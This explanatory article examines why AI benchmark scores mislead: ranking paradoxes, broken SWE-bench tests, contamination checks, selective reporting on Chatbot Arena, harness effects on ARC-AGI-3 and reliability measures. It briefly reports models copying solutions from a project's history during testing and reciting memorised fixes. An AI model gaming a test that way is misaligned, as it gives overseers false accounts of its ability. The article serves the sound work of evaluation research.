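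Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks, including HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, rank models by their mean win rate. With $m$ models and $T$ tasks, the win rate of model $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{(m-1)\,T}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\,i\text{ beats }j\text{ on task }t\,]$$

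Suppose that models A and B compete on five tasks and a weaker model, C, joins later:

| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding, science | A | B | C |
| Translation, summarising | B | C | A |

Before C joins, A beats B on three of five tasks and leads by 60% to 40%. When C joins, A also beats C on three tasks, so its win rate stays at 60%. B beats C on all five, so its win rate rises to 70%, the average of 40% and 100%. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

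The leader therefore depends on which weak models people enter. One could defend this, because C's results show that A is bad enough at two tasks to lose to a weak model, which comparing only A and B could not reveal. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, any method of combining rankings will, for some patterns of votes, let a third candidate affect the order of two others, unless the method lets a single voter decide or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference.

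Averaging the scores instead of the ranks avoids this problem but gives more weight to tasks on which scores differ widely. If A leads by 2 points on each of four tasks and B leads by 10 on the fifth, B has the higher average. Replacing half the labels of the fifth task with random ones would shrink B's lead on it to about 5 points and give A the higher average, without changing the order on any task.

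Zhang and Hardt measured how far label noise and the addition of weaker models could alter the rankings of 18 benchmarks. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the less stable the overall ranking was. The results are worst cases, because a program searched for the most damaging changes and could randomise up to about 99% of a task's labels. In OpenLLM, a varied collection of language tasks, label noise could move a model across 86% of the table. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, adding weaker models could move a top model by at least half the length of the list of top models. But seven of them had only about five models on that list, so half its length is two places.

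### Evidence from 2026

The same reversals occur when a benchmark combines several metrics on one task. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 models on history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and answer length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but fairly fast, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

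Gordienko and colleagues also found conditions that prevent such trouble. For example, the models can sometimes be arranged in a line, perhaps from small to large, so that performance on each metric has a single peak and declines away from it. A majority vote among the metrics then always gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model cannot reverse the order of two others. In 41% of the combinations of models and metrics they tested, all 57 subjects met this condition. Arrow's theorem concerns every possible pattern of votes, and real benchmarks often produce more orderly ones.

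A ranking can also depend on the choice of tasks. *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models at building interactive data dashboards, gives the same ranking under three methods of combining results. Rankings based on random samples of 25 of its 120 tasks put about three of the 28 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking. With 100 tasks, fewer than one pair differed on average, and the top three models were always the same. Any two samples of 100 tasks share most of their tasks, so the 100-task results somewhat overstate how stable the ranking is. Models with similar scores in the middle of the ranking remained hard to separate.

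*MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, reports that rankings shift substantially when models answer several versions of each question instead of one. Four of the top ten models changed rank when the number of versions rose from three to five, but going from five to ten made little difference. For AI agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that a raw leaderboard may combine results from different harnesses and sets of tasks, so a model's rank may partly reflect those differences.

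A developer can also change a ranking deliberately. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's own datasets as a way to rig a vote, and studies whether a developer with a limited budget can choose datasets that put its model first. In the five-task example, A's developer would need to train on only one dataset. If training on the translation data moved A from last place to first on that task, A's win rate would rise to 80% and B's would fall to 60%, even if A did not improve on the other four tasks.

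## Leaked answers, practice for the test and faulty grading

A test set can give a misleading score even if nobody has overused it. A language model's training data may include the test questions or answers, which researchers call **contamination**. Its developers may have trained it heavily on the same kind of question, which raises the score without leaking any test item. Or the grader may pass wrong answers and reject right ones.

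Leaks and practice usually raise a score, but a faulty grader can also lower it. Suppose a model really solves a share $q$ of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share $a$ of correct solutions and accepts a share $b$ of incorrect ones. The measured score is

$$s=q(1-a)+(1-q)\,b$$

If a grader rejects $a=10\%$ of correct solutions and accepts $b=5\%$ of incorrect ones, a model that solves 10% of the tasks scores 13.5%, while one that solves 80% scores 73%. Wrongly rejected solutions therefore matter more as models improve.

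### How a repaired bug becomes a test

A SWE-bench task reuses an issue that a programmer has already resolved, along with the project's own tests. The model never sees the tests, and its solution counts only if it passes all of them. According to Jimenez and colleagues, these include a median of 51 tests per task that check whether the rest of the program still works.

Programmers write such tests to check their own solution, so the tests may reject a different one that works equally well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who added this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name, but that name isn't in the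 user's request. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the company released a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified that August. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts how scores on the new set came to appear regularly in product launches and sales presentations.

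### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required unstated details, such as a function's name. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour missing from the description. For example, one task describes a single issue in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. The other 5.1% had various faults.

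The 59.4% applies only to these 138 hard problems and amounts to 82 of them, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 tended to fail, the audit was also unlikely to find tests that let wrong solutions pass.

If all 82 problems were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the limit. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. One of these tasks, from the website-building toolkit Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Tests that depend on an unstated name favor a model that remembers the original fix over one that can only work out a good solution, so the faulty tests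 made the leaked answers more useful.

OpenAI also checked directly for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 was given the task's description, fix and tests. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected.

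The examples differ in how strongly they suggest a leak. Gemini recited the problem and the fix for one task when given only the task's identification number, which is hard to explain without a leak. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, but the programmer's fix had deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from an older version of the project without seeing the fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Its findings cast doubt mainly on the last few points of progress. Models in 2023 had also trained on public code, yet they solved almost none of the problems, so memorizing answers probably doesn't explain the whole rise since then.

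### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng and colleagues collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and tried to prevent both leaks and unfair tests. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped these licences would deter companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from private code bought from start-ups, and the team kept the remaining 858 secret to check for overfitting later. People rewrote the task descriptions, listed detailed requirements and, where necessary, gave the names that the tests required. The average fix changes 107 lines, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench.

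Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Changes to the harness may account for some of the increase, because Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

OpenAI then audited these tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it, without naming a replacement.

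Some of the faults were tiny. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lenient, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks. A reviewer who checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help had already warned about faulty tests in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. One task asked for a way to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. In another, the tests preserved an old bug, so a correct solution would fail.

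The audit makes the score of 80.3% look suspicious. Apart from the lenient tasks, the engineers found about 25% of tasks broken, mostly because they penalise correct work, and the agents found about 23%. A model that failed all of these could score at most 75 to 77%. Some broken tasks can still be passed, so lucky guesses may explain the higher score, but so may leaks. OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised answers in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Still, Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a warning about memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

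Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's recorded history. Removing test items from the training data would not have prevented this. Switching to another benchmark, DeepSWE, raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points in the firm's combined ranking, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

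Ganhotra's main complaint is that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without listing the broken tasks, so other researchers can't recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish what its reviewers checked and removed, and a separate score on any cleaner subset. Companies also increasingly report results on private benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. Private questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check the grading.

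### How researchers detect contamination

Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. *Soft contamination* explains why matching by meaning is useful: training data can contain the substance of a test question in different words. But these checks cover only the data a developer searches, and if the developer started from somebody else's model, that model may already have been trained on the test questions.

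Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test appears in that data. Other researchers therefore have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

One way is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. GSM8K is a popular collection of primary-school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced **GSM1k**, a private equivalent that Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write without help from language models. Its final 1,205 problems match GSM8K's in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one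 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

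Small drops could be due to chance, because at an accuracy near 80%, the difference between scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A model that shows no drop may still have seen the old test if it is strong enough to solve the new problems anyway. The researchers favour this explanation for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, since the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. A new test is also expensive to write, and it no longer serves this purpose once its questions leak.

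Another way is to test whether a model has memorised the text. The GSM1k researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, averaging the log-probability per character so that they could compare models that split text into different tokens. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have a larger drop on GSM1k, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. One Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning had a large drop, although it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have taught it similar reasoning without showing it the test, which would be practice rather than a leak.

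Direct questioning, as in OpenAI's audit, gives more vivid evidence when a model recites an answer. But a model that doesn't recite an answer may still have seen it. The questioner can also give the answer away by accident, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions that resemble its training data with its scores on questions that don't. Ganhotra cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32 to 62.5% on two older programming benchmarks. Part of these gaps might exist without a leak, because problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

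Finally, researchers can use questions written after the model's training ended. Jimenez and colleagues compared SWE-bench tasks from before 2023 with later ones. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, while ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer ones. They found this reassuring, but the models solved so few tasks that the comparison could hardly have detected a moderate effect from leaked answers. Newer questions may also differ in difficulty, and each new model requires newer questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, therefore keeps collecting problems and records their release dates.

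### Practice for the test

Checking for leaked answers doesn't show how much a model has practised for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines **training on the test task** as any use of knowledge about a test in training a model, other than training on the test items themselves. Some developers add questions and answers to their pretraining data. Others, including the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, have chosen their data mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further and selects pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark examples.

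Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons between models unfair. To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K. They then fitted the formula

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\ln C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $c_e$ marks the point at which models start to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at the same compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

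Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage shrank by more than 90%, to 0.5 points on each test, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It shrank mainly because the older models improved so much. The researchers also reproduced the advantage artificially by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

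Another experiment helps separate the effects of practice from those of leaks. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. In this format, newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the lead grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they stopped listing the options in MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

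These results compare models trained with equal compute, so they don't show that AI stopped improving in 2023. Models trained with more compute still did better, and some newer models were much cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, nearly matched Llama 2 70B. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model mathematics, not just make it familiar with a test. If so, the newer models had a real skill that older ones could gain with a little extra training. The original scores are more useful for choosing a model to use as it is, and the adjusted ones for choosing a model to fine-tune.

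Practice also makes it harder to estimate how fast methods and data improve. After the adjustment, the gain since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of compute was about a sixth as large. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from newer datasets may also come partly from practice, since most of their benchmarks were multiple choice.

### Later tests of equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, then measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, using Kendall's $\tau$:

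$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

The average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, so much of the apparent disagreement seems to come from unequal preparation. But the largest models had 14 billion parameters, and most benchmarks were multiple choice, so the finding may not extend to leading models or long tasks such as fixing software.

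The adjusted score also depends on what each model practises on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. They therefore prepared models with reinforcement learning instead. Each model trained first on a single problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second step, it earned a reward for giving the answer that most of its attempts agreed on.

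In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the base model by an average of 27 points on mathematics. This lead almost vanished after every model received Wang and Heckel's preparation. Only a few models kept a consistent advantage, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model. This result fits Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model's reasoning brings large gains.

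To check whether training on the test questions inflates scores even without the answers, Wang and Heckel trained on one half of MATH500 and tested on the other. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. It is less clear whether their preparation only familiarises a model with the task, since reinforcement learning may also improve its reasoning. Either way, a training recipe deserves little credit for a 27-point gain if one solved example and a set of unanswered questions can produce nearly the same result. Outsiders cannot make this correction for most leading commercial models, because it requires changing the model's parameters.

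## How test conditions and selective reporting raise scores

A benchmark with secret questions and an accurate grader can still give a misleading impression of a model. The people who publish a score choose which version of the model to report, which harness to run it in and how much to spend on each question, and they often don't disclose these choices.

### Publishing the best of many versions

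Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores by assuming that a model with score $s_i$ beats one with score $s_j$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_i-s_j)/400}}$$

so a model with a 50-point lead should win 57% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and found that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

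This practice raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If each of $N$ versions has the true score $s$ and each measured score has a standard error $\sigma$, the highest measured score is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat s_{\max}]=s+m_N\,\sigma$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A developer who publishes the best of ten equally good versions should therefore expect a score about 1.5 standard errors too high.

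Picking the best of several runs or versions raises a score more when the standard error is larger. On AIME'24, R1-Distill averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points between runs. The best of ten runs would therefore score about 36% on average, almost as much as the 37.0% that DeepScaleR reached through real improvement. Chatbot Arena scores vary less. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 14 points. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, estimates a gain of about 11 points under the same conditions.

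Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, about 50 points from testing 20 versions. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that this number depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ, and that their simulation combines luck with real differences in quality. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the winner's measured score lies on average $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the true average, and luck accounts for a share $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that gap. With $\sigma=6$ and $\tau=10$, the best of ten versions would score about 18 points above the average, with about 13 points from real differences in quality and 5 from luck.

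Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the developer releases the winning version, but Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed this. The winner is also only the version that the site's visitors like best. A competitor who submits a single version can't choose the best of several.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one benefits from that noise.

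The sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues believe that only certain companies knew they could test many versions, while Arena says that any developer may do this and that it published its policy in March 2024. Neither side is neutral, since Arena is defending its own site and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If 3,000 votes produced an 11-point bias, another 3,000 votes after the selection would roughly halve it. Arena said that if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Publishing every result would let readers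 work out how much selection might have added.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

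The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so poor at the benchmark's games. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much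 text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder reported ARC Prize's response that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results both with and without these settings. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

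The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates what this gap shows. The adapted harness contains no rules or solutions for the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out, so the higher score is good evidence of an ability that the standard harness hid. The standard score is a narrower measure of how well a model plays when it has to select which parts of its reasoning to write down. It is the better basis for comparing companies' models because all of them face the same conditions. The adapted score is more useful to someone who plans to use OpenAI's model in OpenAI's own software.

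Other harnesses add abilities of their own. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in one that let it run code, and the model wrote a separate program to find its way through a maze game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Tools can greatly help a weak model. ARC Prize describes how Tufa Labs won an early prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. This is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the two results may not come from the same games.

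Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress over time. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, using the official harness of the time, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, using the adapted harness. GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% is the fairer comparison. Progress was still very fast, but about 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise came from the change of harness.

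### Effort, money and attempts

Developers can also raise a score by letting the model think longer. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness and published what each test cost, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
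| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the standard harness, a company could truthfully report a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 62.7% for the same model, depending on the effort setting. With the adapted harness, effort hardly affects the score, so choosing the best of the six results adds little. Spending more did not generally raise the score. The maximum effort setting cost the least in both harnesses, probably because a model that works out a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it.

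A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose model A solves each problem 40% of the time and model B 30% of the time. If B's developer allows three attempts and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, B scores $1-0.7^3$, or 66%, which is higher than A's 40% on a single attempt, although A is better. With three attempts, A would score 78%.

Whether extra attempts are legitimate depends on how people will use the model. A programmer with reliable tests can generate three fixes and keep one that passes, so the three-attempt score is useful. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't tell which of three answers is right, so the single-attempt score is more relevant unless the system can choose an answer itself. A fair comparison gives both models the same budget and the same way of choosing, or shows how each model's score changes as its budget grows.

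### Right once or right every time

Some uses require a model to be right every time, and a high average score can hide how often it falls short of that. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on every question six times.

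They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in all. If the model gets question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, the estimate for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

Under this strict standard, a model that answers correctly in 23 of its 24 attempts at a family (96%) gets an estimate of only 33% for that family.

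The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it sometimes refused to answer.

An average of 86% is higher than one might expect. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one attempt and 97.5% correctly on all four of four attempts, so it mostly fails the same few questions each time.

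Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the top models solved nearly every family at least once in 16 attempts. That is weak evidence, since one correct answer to any of a family's four questions counts as solving it. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. For many of these models, that looks more like a missing ability than an occasional slip.

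Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning helped little with it. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its score on the stricter measure from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

Selection affects these results too, but in the opposite direction. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several existing models had failed it, so models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. Individual human testers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row right, so the results don't show that people are more reliable.

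### Passing the tests and being merged

A model can also pass a test without producing work that people would use. For a study of SWE-bench Verified published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by AI models and decide whether they would merge each one. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests, and in its main analysis METR counted any that had failed as rejected.

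Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers did not know which changes were which, and accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still about 24 points lower than under the automated grader, and METR concluded that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged.

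The size of the adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true rate were 55%, the model in the example would score 62% instead of 50%, and at 81% it would score 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap is still too large to be mainly due to fussy reviewers, and it appeared in all three projects.

Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The causes differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

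METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and could not revise its work after a review, whereas a human programmer usually can. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. But METR helped the models in other ways, by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The results are therefore best read as a warning against treating a benchmark score as the share of real issues that a model can resolve without further help.

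The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR notes that later models might perform differently. The adjusted merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but when METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

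## Whether benchmarks measure one general ability

Leaked answers, faulty graders and lucky runs can distort any single benchmark, but they rarely distort all benchmarks in the same way. Combining many benchmarks should therefore average out some of the errors, provided the benchmarks measure something in common. They seem to, since a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and science questions too. One number can summarise much of this pattern, but it is harder to establish whether that number measures a general ability.

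### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain this. Researchers can apply **factor analysis**, the method that grew out of his work, to AI by treating benchmarks as the tests and models as the test-takers.

Researchers first rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If there is only one factor, the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $b$ is

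$$z_{ib}=\lambda_b\,g_i+e_{ib}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's position on the factor, which also has a variance of 1. The loading $\lambda_b$ shows how closely the benchmark follows the factor, and $e_{ib}$ is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. If these specific parts are independent of each other and of the factor, the correlation between benchmarks $a$ and $b$ is $\lambda_a\lambda_b$. For example, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. The factor accounts for 81% of the variance in the first and 64% in the second. The formula can fail to fit the data, because with twelve benchmarks, only 12 loadings have to reproduce 66 correlations.

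*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to twelve benchmarks. Each has a variance of 1, so the total is 12, and the first weighted sum had a variance of 9.53, or 79.4% of the total. If every pair of $p$ benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, this share would be

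$$\frac{1+(p-1)\,r}{p}$$

The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, which gives a share of 81%. The large share is therefore mostly another way of saying that the benchmarks are strongly correlated. Both studies also used scores from the firm Artificial Analysis, so they confirm each other less than they might seem to.

Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by comparing the data with random numbers. In Zhu's data, the second weighted sum had a variance of 0.91, below the 1.57 it needed to stand out from random data of the same size, so Zhu kept one factor. Zhu also cites a study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number depends on both the data and the rule for keeping factors.

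### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These methods work best when every model has taken every test, but developers stop using old benchmarks once they saturate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used a formula that can cope with the gaps:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(a\,(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

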